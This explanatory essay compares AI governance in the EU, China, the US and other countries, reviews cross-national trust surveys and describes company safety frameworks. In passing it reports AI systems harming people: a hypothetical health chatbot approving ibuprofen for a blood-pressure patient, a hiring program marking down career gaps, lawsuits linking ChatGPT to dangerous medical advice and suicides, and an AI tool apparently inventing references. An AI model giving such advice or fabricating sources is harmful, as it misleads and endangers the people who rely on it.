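# National approaches to AI regulation and public trust in governments, companies and individual choice

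## What are the ways of governing AI, and what does it mean to trust them?

AI governance is the set of rules and institutions by which a society decides what artificial intelligence systems may do and who is responsible for the damage when they fail. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) outline the three best-known approaches: the European Union stresses precaution and public authority, the United States stresses innovation and leaves much to the market, and China combines state-led development with central political control. Citizens also differ in how far they trust governments, companies and their own judgement with the technology. Comparisons require careful wording because "regulation" and "trust" each cover several things that can vary independently.

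### Where responsibility can lie

Suppose a software company develops a chatbot that gives health advice and puts it on the market. In regulatory terms, the company is the provider, and a pharmacy chain that puts the chatbot on its website is the deployer. A man who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks the chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back, and it tells him to go ahead. He should talk to a pharmacist first, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, together with some of these tablets, harm the kidneys. Whose job was it to prevent this advice?

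One way to govern AI is through state law, meaning binding rules that a legislature or government makes and that regulators or courts enforce. Such a law might require the software company to test its chatbot on drug interactions before release, and allow a regulator to fine it for skipping the tests. The main advantage of state law is that the company cannot opt out. But parliaments are slow, and the officials who draft the rules often know less about the system than the engineers who built it.

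Under self-regulation, AI companies write and enforce their own rules, alone or through an industry body. The software company might decide that its chatbot must send anyone who asks about mixing medicines to a pharmacist, and have its own staff check that it does. The people who write such a rule know the product and can put the rule into effect within a week. But they also make their living from the product, and they can drop the rule just as quickly.

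Individual responsibility leaves users to decide whether and how to use an AI tool, check its output and bear the consequences. The man with the sore back sees a disclaimer under the chat window that the answer is not medical advice, and it is up to him to check it against the leaflet that came with his tablets. This approach costs the state and the company almost nothing and leaves adults free to use what they like. But it assumes that users have AI literacy, the knowledge and skill needed to understand AI, use it and judge its output. The man may be unable to judge the chatbot's answer, since he asked because he did not know it himself.

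Two mixed forms are common. In co-regulation, the state sets goals or duties and industry writes the detailed rules under supervision. Parliament might require automated health advice to be safe, leave providers and doctors' associations to design a standard test, and let a regulator reject the test if it is too easy. Soft law consists of guidelines, principles and codes that a government issues without penalties for ignoring them. A health ministry could publish recommendations for medical chatbots, and a provider could ignore them all without breaking the law. Soft law may still have some force, for instance if hospitals refuse to buy from providers that ignore it.

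A real chatbot usually falls under several of these arrangements at once. Even in a country without a special AI law, older rules on medicines, misleading advertising or negligence may well apply to the pharmacy's chatbot as they do to its staff. When people say a country relies on self-regulation, they mean that self-regulation is its main approach.

### What makes a country's regulation strict

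A country's regulatory tradition consists of its habits of making rules, its capacity to enforce them, and its preference for acting before or after harm occurs. People who call one country "stricter" than another may mean any of these.

The written rules are the easiest part to compare, because anyone can read in a statute who has which duties and how high the fines go. A regulator's capacity is harder to see, because it depends on staff, money, expertise and legal powers. For example, a regulator with no right to see a provider's test records cannot find out whether the tests took place. Regulation can also apply before or after harm occurs. A drug manufacturer has to show that a drug is safe enough before selling it, while most health books need no such proof, and the courts get involved only if somebody complains. A legislature could treat a health chatbot either way.

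Two imaginary countries, Norland and Southland, regulate health chatbots differently. In Norland every health chatbot needs a licence, and the law provides for fines of a tenth of a company's turnover. But the licensing office has five employees, none of whom can read code, and it has never fined anyone. Southland's law on the subject is a single sentence that forbids companies to mislead consumers about their health. But its consumer agency employs engineers and can demand internal documents, and its courts award damages large enough to hurt a pharmacy chain. Norland's written rules are far stricter, but a provider would probably worry more about Southland, and might test its chatbot thoroughly before launching there even though no law requires it.

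The EU's AI Act is one text for all 27 member states, but each state appoints and pays for the authorities that enforce much of it. Two countries can therefore have identical written rules but quite different enforcement. The common claim that stricter law produces more trust is incomplete unless it is clear whether "stricter" refers to the rules or to their enforcement, and counting statutes measures only the rules.

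### Four attitudes that are easy to confuse

Public opinion about AI also includes four distinct attitudes. Trust in AI is the belief that a system works well enough to rely on, for example that a chatbot's answer about ibuprofen is correct. Trust in a regulator is the belief that a government or other body will regulate AI effectively or responsibly. Support for regulation is the desire for rules, whoever writes them. Perceived adequacy is the belief that existing laws and safeguards are enough to make AI safe, regardless of what the laws say.

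Suppose a polling firm calls Renata, a retired school secretary, to ask about AI. She uses the health chatbot most weeks and has found it sensible, so she mostly trusts it. She strongly agrees that AI requires regulation, and would like compulsory tests and heavy fines. She does not trust her government to regulate AI responsibly, because the last health minister left office for a job with the company that had sold the ministry its software. She cannot name any of the present rules, but she is certain they are not enough.

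Renata's views are consistent. She wants a strict law partly because she distrusts the government. If the duties are in a statute, the next minister has less room to do favours, and she can go to court if the ministry doesn't enforce them. Her brother trusts the government completely and sees no need for new rules, because he is sure it would have acted by now if there were any danger. A journalist who took "trusts the government to regulate AI" to mean "wants the government to regulate AI" would misunderstand both of them.

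Perceived adequacy is also a poor guide to the law itself. Renata would have given the same last answer under Norland's rules or Southland's, unless a scandal or court case had brought the rules to her attention.

### The main surveys

Much of the recent cross-national evidence on these attitudes comes from seven studies. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, covers the most countries, with 47. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research institute, has done two rounds of surveys. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) covers 25 countries, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert and three Pew colleagues, 2026) covers 37. Pew questioned more than 50,000 people for the second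 round, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026).

The market research company Ipsos runs a yearly AI Monitor. Ipsos (2025) covered 30 countries, and Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covered 32. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presents a survey that the polling company Gallup published in September 2026. Like Pew's survey, it covers 37 countries, and it came out only five days after Pew's, so the two are easy to mix up. Lundgren and Tallberg's study differs from the others because its core is a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random.

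| Study | Date | Countries | Sample and method | Main questions on attitudes or regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne and KPMG, Gillespie and colleagues | November 2024 to mid-January 2025 | 47 | 48,340 people; online, at least 1,000 per country, matched to the population on gender, age and region | Trust in AI systems; expectations of how governments and organisations should regulate AI |
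| Pew 2025, Poushter and colleagues | January to June 2025 | 25 | 28,333 adults outside the US, plus US panels of 3,605 and 5,023; national samples by phone, face to face or online | How much trust in one's own country, the EU, the US and China "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively" |
| Pew 2026, Lippert | February to June 2026 | 37 | More than 50,000 people | Trust in China, the US and the EU to regulate AI |
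| Ipsos AI Monitor 2025, Ipsos | 21 March to 4 April 2025 | 30 | 23,216 adults under 75; online | Agree or disagree: "I trust the government of ... to regulate AI responsibly" |
| Ipsos AI Monitor 2026, Ipsos | Published 2 June 2026 | 32 | Fifth yearly round | Whether AI products make people excited or nervous, and have more benefits than drawbacks |
| Gallup 2026, Diego-Rosell | Published 22 September 2026 | 37 | General population, including people who have never used AI | Feelings about AI, such as optimism and worry |
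| Conjoint experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg | December 2025 | 7 | 14,239 adults; online panels with quotas for age, gender and education | "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation"; choices between pairs of proposals |

Pew and Ipsos both measure trust in a regulator, but their questions differ in wording and format. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) uses the word "effectively", while Ipsos uses "responsibly". Someone who thinks a ministry is competent but corrupt would therefore give Pew a more favourable answer than Ipsos. Pew also names the country where Ipsos names its government, and a respondent who dislikes the current cabinet may still think well of the country's courts and agencies. Pew's respondents pick one of four levels of trust or say they are not sure. Ipsos's respondents react to a ready-made statement, a format that tends to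 draw some extra agreement from people who have no firm view. Because of these differences, a gap of a few points between the two surveys in the same country means very little.

Much of the AI law that applies in Germany or Greece is made by the EU, so a German who trusts "Germany" to regulate AI may be thinking of the wrong legislature. Pew's separate question about the EU helps with this.

Questions about trust in companies need the same care. Ipsos asked people whether they trust that companies using AI will "protect my personal data", which is narrower than trusting a company to decide how safe its own chatbot should be. Lundgren and Tallberg measured confidence in technology companies and in government on seven-point scales and asked separately whether AI requires regulation, so readers can check whether these attitudes are correlated.

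"AI" does not mean the same thing to everybody. Pew described it as something "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognizing speech and pictures. Lau and Nugroho describe in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* how Gallup tested an abstract definition while preparing the AI questions for its World Poll. In trial interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025, the definition confused people, most of whom thought of chatbots when they heard "AI". Gallup named specific tools and common uses instead. It also replaced a question that made people choose between "hopeful" and "worried" with separate yes-or-no questions about each feeling, because many people were both. People who have never heard of AI skip the questions on attitudes, so the resulting percentages leave out part of the public, and that part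 could be large in countries where AI is still little known.

How the pollsters found their respondents probably matters most. In 2025, Pew telephoned people in 13 of its 25 countries, met them face to face in ten, and used online or mixed panels in Australia and the United States. It recruits its American panel from randomly drawn home addresses, which gives nearly every adult a chance of selection. Counting everyone who refused or dropped out along the way, the response rate for the American trust questions was 3 percent, and Pew weights the results to correct for the imbalance. The Melbourne, Ipsos, and Lundgren and Tallberg samples are entirely online. Matching an online sample to the census on age and gender does not make it represent people who are offline. This is a minor problem in Germany but a serious one in India or South Africa, where online respondents are likely to be richer,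 more urban and better educated than the population. Pew interviewed face to face in both of those countries, so its Indian respondents and Melbourne's come from rather different groups.

Face-to-face interviews also have a drawback, because some people will hesitate to criticise their government to a stranger. People in China may hesitate to do so in any survey, online or not. The 2025 Pew and Ipsos surveys did not include China, but the Melbourne study and the experiment did.

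Pew often summarizes its results as a median, the figure for the middle country when all are ranked. This median gives Hungary as much weight as India, and it can shift just because the list of countries changes, as Pew's list did between 2025 and 2026. Following the same countries over time is a safer way to measure trends. Gillespie and colleagues did this for 17 countries, surveying them in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and again two years later.

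Two of the sponsors have a commercial interest in AI. KPMG, which advises companies on AI, paid for part of the Melbourne study, though the university team conducted and reported the research independently. ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026) notes that Microsoft is Gallup's partner in the 37-country survey.

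## How do countries divide responsibility for AI between state, companies and users?

The best-known classification of digital regulation is in *Digital Empires* (2023) by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. Bradford distinguishes a market-driven American model, a state-driven Chinese model and a rights-driven European model, covering the same three powers that Lundgren and Tallberg compare. She emphasizes rights more than precaution in the European model, with legislators and courts protecting individuals against both companies and the state. The book came out before the EU passed the AI Act and before most other AI laws existed, so those laws are a reasonable test of her classification.

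### The European Union

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, though parts of it do not apply yet. The European Commission's official guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists four levels of AI systems, sorted by the harm they could do. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or character and treating them worse for it), emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the mass scraping of photos to build face databases. High-risk uses are legal but come with many duties. They include exam scoring, credit scoring, robot-assisted surgery and software that sorts job applications. The main duty for limited-risk systems is openness. A chatbot, for example, must make clear that it is a machine. The lowest level covers most other AI, including spam filters and video games, and comes with practically no duties.

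General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, have their own chapter in the EU's AI Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, the rules for these models depend on their capabilities rather than on a particular use. Every provider must publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks and report incidents.

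Providers carry most of the responsibility for high-risk systems. Before selling a system, they must assess and reduce its risks, check the training data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and confirm that the system meets the requirements. Providers do this last check themselves for most of the listed uses, and only biometric systems may need an outside body. The European Commission's *Article 26*, an annotated copy of that part of the Act, lists lighter duties for deployers, who must follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person with authority in charge of oversight, keep the system's logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

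The requirements are general. For example, a high-risk system must be accurate to an "appropriate" level, but the Act gives no figure. Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are to supply the figures and test methods, and their committees include many engineers from industry. The law presumes that a provider who follows their published standards complies with the Act. This co-regulation has gone slowly so far. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission asked for the standards in 2023, the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first finished standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

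Under the EU AI Act, fines for banned practices go up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches the limit is €15 million or 3 percent. National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, part of the European Commission, which supervises general-purpose models.

The EU gives individual users very little legal responsibility for AI, although in practice they still bear the risk of acting on a wrong answer. The amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, exempts people who use AI in "a purely personal non-professional activity" from the duties of a deployer. Someone who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen for personal use therefore has no obligations under the Act and doesn't have to check the answer. The chatbot's provider keeps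 all its duties.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act on 8 July 2026, before the Act's main part had applied. It postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028. According to the preamble, the dates were moved because the technical standards and the national authorities that should have enforced the rules were late.

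How much the delay matters depends on the system, because the law exempts some products already on sale. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start, it may keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but there is no such deadline for systems sold to private buyers. Most software changes often, so the exemption will probably end sooner for a hiring program than for a hospital scanner, though it also gives providers a reason to call their updates minor.

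Other changes also reduced companies' obligations. Makers of industrial machinery will follow the machinery law instead of the full AI Act, mid-sized companies get some of the relief that small ones already had, and the duty to train staff in AI literacy is weaker.

But the Omnibus also made the Act stricter in places. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers apps made for this purpose, as well as general image generators if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office control over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI inside the largest platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect company premises, demand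 access to a system, and charge a company that refuses up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of refusal.

Critics disagree about how much of this is deregulation. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act overregulation and finds the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly give Brussels more time. Almost all of the high-risk duties are still in the text, but the sixteen-month delay may still matter to a job applicant who expected protection in August 2026.

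### China

China regulates AI through binding rules for particular kinds of service rather than a single AI law. Ministries, chiefly the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, have written these rules on top of general laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide for companies written by lawyers, traces the series back to rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022. Those rules forbid companies to use people's habits to charge them unreasonably different prices, and require apps to let users turn off personalised recommendations. Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning artificial voices, faces, text and video, followed in January 2023, and rules on generative AI later that year.

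Providers have to do much of this before anyone uses the service. If a recommendation or synthesis service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must file its algorithm with the regulator and carry out a security assessment. This condition reflects the government's worry about public opinion and mobilisation, and it covers most popular apps.

China has required labels on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025. The content must carry a visible mark and a hidden one in the file, and nobody may tamper with them, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). DeepSeek, Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and other large firms introduced watermarks, disclaimers and detection tools to comply. App stores must also ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and check its labelling material.

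In China, users have legal duties too. People who publish AI-generated content online must declare it and use the platform's labelling function, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). A provider may supply a picture without a visible label if the user asks for one, but the user agreement must make the user responsible for labelling and the provider must keep a record for at least six months, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content*. A student in Chengdu who posts an AI-made video of a flood therefore has to label it, while a student in Lyon who does the same for fun has no such duty under the AI Act because personal use is exempt.

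China's newest rules cover chatbots that behave like people. The regulator published a draft in December 2025 and took comments until late January. Five government bodies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July (段, 王 and colleagues, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 2026). The rules apply to services that offer "sustained emotional interaction", but not to customer service, work assistants, education or research (Xinhua, *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots*, 2026). Providers must remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, step in when a user shows signs of dependency or severe distress, and let users control their own data. Minors may not have AI romantic partners or virtual relatives (Sixth Tone, *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*, 2026).

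*人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) summarises the list of forbidden content. It begins with material that endangers national security or incites people to overthrow the socialist system, and goes on to encouragement of suicide, the extraction of private information, and excessive flattery that makes users dependent. One regulator enforces both political censorship and child protection under the same rule, a combination that is unusual to a Western reader.

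Companies seem to take the rules seriously. Shortly before they took effect, three of the biggest chatbot services, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, announced they were suspending their AI agent features. Xinhua, the state news agency, doesn't give the companies' reasons, but given the timing, the rules were probably a factor.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on AI. The president wants few rules, but states keep passing them, and almost anyone can sue in court.

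In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which seeks to have national AI rules override or block state laws, known as pre-emption. The order directs federal agencies to identify state AI laws that conflict with national policy, challenge them in court, and make some federal funding depend on whether states follow that policy. It exempts state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states' own purchases of AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the president needs Congress or a court to do that. In 2025 House Republicans tried to ban state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. The White House sent Congress new recommendations for a national law in March 2026.

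The federal government relies on soft law to govern the most powerful models. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, lets developers choose whether to give the government exclusive access to a new model for up to thirty days before release.

California has gone furthest among the states. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employee whistleblowers, with penalties of up to a million dollars per violation. A second law, SB 243, requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human and should take a break. China requires a similar reminder every two hours for all users. Both governments were concerned about lonely teenagers, though their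 approaches to AI otherwise have little in common.

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 and takes effect in January 2027. In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law against discrimination by AI in areas such as jobs, housing and loans. The legislature postponed the law before it took effect, and in spring 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that starts in 2027 and relies more on telling people about automated decisions. This retreat looks much like the EU's, which happened in the same few months.

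The United States relies on lawsuits for much of what regulators do in Europe. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that they mainly accuse the company of presenting its chatbot, ChatGPT, as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints link ChatGPT to delusions, dangerous medical advice and suicides. OpenAI responds that its protections for young users lead the industry. More than a dozen private suits are also under way.

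As in the imaginary Southland, a general ban on misleading consumers is enough for this. The prospect of damages may change a company's behaviour long before a verdict, and jury awards have no fixed upper limit like the percentages in the AI Act. But a case takes years, and nobody knows exactly what the law requires until it ends.

### Smaller powers and unfinished laws

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the Asian law most similar to the European one. It defines a class of "high-impact" AI that includes hiring and loan decisions. It requires providers to manage risks and tell users about the AI, and large foreign companies to name a representative in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars), a small sum for a global company, and the government promised not to collect fines for at least the first year.

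Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 sets up a headquarters under the prime minister and allows the government to investigate harmful cases and give advice. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, but the act imposes no fines. Ministries also issue voluntary guidelines for business.

The United Kingdom has no general AI law. A 2023 government paper set out five principles, including fairness and transparency, and left existing regulators to apply them in fields such as medicine, finance and data protection. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests powerful models but cannot stop their release. Singapore also relies on voluntary frameworks, along with free testing software, AI Verify, and narrow bans, such as on deepfakes of election candidates.

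India published AI governance guidelines in November 2025 that advise against a separate AI law for now. Three months later, it required platforms to label AI-generated content and to remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order. India thus generally relies on soft law but is stricter than Europe on deepfakes.

In December 2024, Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill with European-style risk classes, a right to an explanation and fines of up to 50 million reais, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. South Africa's government withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026 after journalists found that its reference list included academic works that do not exist. The responsible minister thought that an AI tool had probably made them up and that nobody had checked. Both countries' data protection laws already cover some automated decisions.

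### How well do the three models fit?

Bradford's scheme explains the starting points well. Only China's chatbot rules open with state security, only the European law bases its highest risk classes on fundamental rights, and only the US federal government goes to court to block rules on companies. The scheme also allows for mixtures of these models, and Bradford expected the United States to move towards the European one.

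It fits less well inside each bloc. California regulates AI more heavily than Japan or Britain does, so "market-driven" describes the US federal government better than the country. Much of the Chinese regime protects consumers from companies, for example by limiting price discrimination and letting users turn off recommendations, and those rules would fit in European law. EU officials defended the Omnibus largely on grounds of competitiveness. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary from a European research project, describes the result as a compromise between innovation, business interests and the protection of the public, which is roughly what the Korean government wants too.

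Over a longer period, the national models look even less permanent. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel compared decades of American and European rules on health, safety and the environment. From the 1960s to the late 1980s, the United States was usually more cautious than Europe. It tightened drug approval in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in Europe, and banned most spray cans with ozone-destroying gases in 1978, well before the European Community acted. After about 1990, Europe became the more cautious of the two. It restricted hormones in beef, genetically modified crops and many industrial chemicals, while the United States mostly did not.

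Vogel attributes the difference between European and American regulation mostly to events and politics rather than national character. In Europe, a run of scandals such as mad cow disease made voters demand protection and doubt official reassurance. In the United States, public pressure for new rules declined, Republicans turned against regulation, and courts and officials wanted firmer scientific proof of harm before approving a rule.

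Other researchers doubt that the reversal was so complete. James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues (2005) drew a random sample of 100 risks from a list of nearly 2,900 and compared how strictly Europe and the United States regulated them. They found only a slight shift towards European precaution, which suggests that famous cases like beef hormones exaggerate the change. This criticism is fair, but neither account supports the idea of a cautious Europe and a carefree America, because Vogel argues that the two sides swapped places within a generation and the 2005 study suggests they were never very far apart.

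AI law may be at the start of another such change. The Commission dropped a planned directive on AI liability in 2025, and the Omnibus followed in 2026. Over the same period, American states passed their first laws on frontier models and chatbots. It is too early to call this a reversal, because the AI Act, even with its delays, requires more of companies than any American law. Still, a country's approach to AI in 2026 reflects its current politics as well as its regulatory tradition, and the two are hard to separate after so few years.

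### One hiring tool under four legal systems

Suppose a software company sells a supermarket chain a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and the chain uses it to fill a manager's post. The program was trained on ten years of the chain's own hiring decisions, in which most successful candidates were men with unbroken careers, so it marks down anyone with a gap. Marta, who stayed at home with her children for three years, ranks 212th out of 240 and is rejected within the hour.

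In the European Union, the program will be regulated as high-risk from December 2027. The software company will have to examine its training data for bias, document the system and certify its compliance. The supermarket will have to assign a competent person to oversee the program, inform workers' representatives if it affects staff, and tell applicants that it is being used. Marta will be able to demand that the supermarket explain the program's role and the main reasons for the decision, a right set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. If the program was on the market before that date and its design stays the same, she will probably not have these protections.

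The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's older privacy law, already helps job applicants by restricting decisions that a machine makes alone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that even a score can count as such a decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. A supermarket that uses software to rank applicants and never looks below the top twenty would have trouble arguing that a human decided. The software company may now use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or disability, to test the program for bias under strict conditions, because the Omnibus extended that permission.

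If a supermarket's hiring program discriminates against a woman who applies for a job, the supermarket is liable. European equality law covers rules that look neutral but disadvantage women, and once she shows facts that suggest discrimination, the supermarket has to disprove it. In Germany, her compensation would be capped at three months' salary if she would not have been hired even without the discrimination. A fine under the AI Act could be far larger, but she would not receive any of it. Her claim against the software company is weak because the EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination.

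In California, companies that make hiring software have no general duty to certify anything. State civil rights rules in force since October 2025 clarify that the ban on employment discrimination covers automated systems, and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. Testing for bias is voluntary, but a court may consider whether a company tested and how well, which gives companies a strong reason to do so. From January 2027, large employers that let software replace human judgement in hiring must also tell applicants beforehand, explain the outcome on request and, in some cases, let applicants opt out. These 2027 requirements do not apply if a recruiter really reviews the software's rankings.

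Marta can complain to the state's civil rights department or sue, and the law sets no cap on her damages. She may also be able to sue the software company. California's highest court decided in 2023 that a business acting as an employer's agent can itself be liable for discrimination. In the federal case *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who applied unsuccessfully for more than a hundred jobs is suing Workday, whose software many of the employers used. The judge let the case go forward on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 allowed other applicants over forty to join. Workday denies the accusation. A final ruling for the applicants would expose the software provider to damages in a way that European equality law does not.

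In China, the rules on human-like chatbots do not apply because they exclude work tools. If the program runs on a recruitment website, the rules on recommendation algorithms probably apply, since they cover algorithms that rank and select. The supermarket has to follow the Personal Information Protection Law, which requires companies to make automated decisions transparent and fair and to assess their impact in advance. Marta can ask for an explanation, and she can reject a decision that a machine made alone if it seriously affects her.

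Suing is possible but rarely worth the trouble. Chinese law forbids employers to discriminate against women, and since 2023 it has expressly banned questions about a candidate's children. But it doesn't clearly define indirect discrimination, which includes penalizing career gaps. Awards are also small. In a model case that the Supreme People's Court published for other judges to follow, a resort had to pay 10,000 yuan, roughly 1,400 dollars, to an applicant it had rejected because she came from Henan province. A dispute with the internet regulator would cost the company much more than a lawsuit from Marta.

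**Japan.** Under voluntary government guidelines, the software company should check its program for bias and keep documentation. The supermarket may not treat men and women differently in recruitment. But Japanese law recognises only a few specific forms of indirect sex discrimination, such as unjustified height requirements, and career gaps are not among them. The labour ministry can advise a company, and publish its name if it ignores a formal recommendation.

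Marta can ask for an explanation or a human decision, but she has no general right to either. She can also sue the supermarket for damages under the civil code, but she would have to prove that it acted wrongfully, and Japanese employers have had wide freedom in choosing whom to hire since a 1973 Supreme Court judgment. Most likely, she would bear the loss herself.

### Strictness, capacity and timing

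New York City has a real law that resembles Norland's strict but weakly enforced licence. Since 2023, employers there have had to get a yearly independent bias audit of software that largely decides whom they hire or promote, and to tell candidates about the software. As written, the law is stricter than any rule that now applies to such tools in the EU. But the city mostly waited for complaints, and it received two in two years. When it examined 32 companies, it found one problem. In December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors reported at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

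Few countries have had an audit like that for their AI rules, so the enforcement capacity column is the least certain in the table. The placements are rough judgements based on legal powers, fines and what regulators have done so far. The last column shows whether the rules mainly apply before or after harm occurs.

| Country | Strictness of the written rules | Enforcement capacity | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
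| European Union | High: bans, many duties for high-risk uses, fines up to 7 percent of turnover | Uneven: strong powers for the AI Office, late start for national authorities | Before, but high-risk duties begin only in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| China | High for services to the public, lower for tools used inside companies | High against companies; individuals gain little in court | Before: algorithm filing and security assessment |
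| United States, federal level | Low: no general AI law, voluntary access to frontier models | High in principle, but partly directed against state laws | After |
| California | Medium: frontier models, chatbots, automated hiring | High: attorney general, civil rights agency, private suits | Both |
| New York | Medium: frontier law from 2027, city audits of hiring tools | Weak record on hiring audits; frontier law untested | Before |
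| Colorado | Medium, narrower since 2026 | Untested | Both, from 2027 |
| South Korea | Medium: European-style duties | Low for now: small fines and a grace period | Before |
| Japan | Low: no penalties in the AI law | Low: advice and publicity | After, under older laws |
| United Kingdom | Low for AI as such | Medium to high, depending on the sector regulator | Mostly after |
| India | Low, except for labels and removal of content | Uneven | Mostly after; labels before publication |
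| Singapore | Low: voluntary frameworks, a few narrow bans | High, where a binding rule exists | Voluntary tests before, older laws after |
| Brazil | Low so far; high if the bill passes | Medium: existing data protection authority | After; the bill would add duties before |
| South Africa | Low: draft policy withdrawn | Low to medium: existing data protection regulator | After |

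## What rules do AI companies set for themselves, and who has confidence in them?

Most binding AI rules apply to particular uses, such as hiring. The company that builds a new general-purpose model still mostly decides whether it is safe enough to release. Even where the law requires a risk assessment, as in the EU and California, the company carries it out. The largest developers have written rules for making release decisions, and a few have begun to let outsiders observe the process.

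### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a document in which a company commits to certain precautions if its models become dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later, but the commitments contain no penalty for failing to do so. By December 2025, twelve companies had published theirs, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

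Most frameworks begin with thresholds, descriptions of abilities that would make a model dangerous. In the version that METR compared, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. If a model reaches that threshold, the company has to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. The company sets the threshold, and its own staff judge what counts as significant help. The EU's AI Office can read the frameworks of companies that signed its code of practice, but elsewhere outsiders mostly see only what the company publishes.

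Next, the company tests the model. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI gave biologists a version that refused no requests, let them try their own scenarios, and asked how much the answers would help a novice. It also invites outside organisations to run their own tests. In a questionnaire, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, that testers received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidate. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside testers sign non-disclosure agreements and that the company reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI offers to pay them, and the payment never depends on the result.

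The company then reports its results, usually in a "system card" or risk report. Few people can check whether the report is right, though anyone can see whether it exists. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and the dispute went no further.

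Finally, the company's leaders decide on the release. METR found conditions for stopping a release in nine of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for stopping development in eight. These rules affected a release in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that its new Claude Opus 4 had reached the weapons threshold and so released it with the stricter protections. The checks on release decisions are mostly internal. Anthropic, for example, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of its board. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and that it approves the reviewers.

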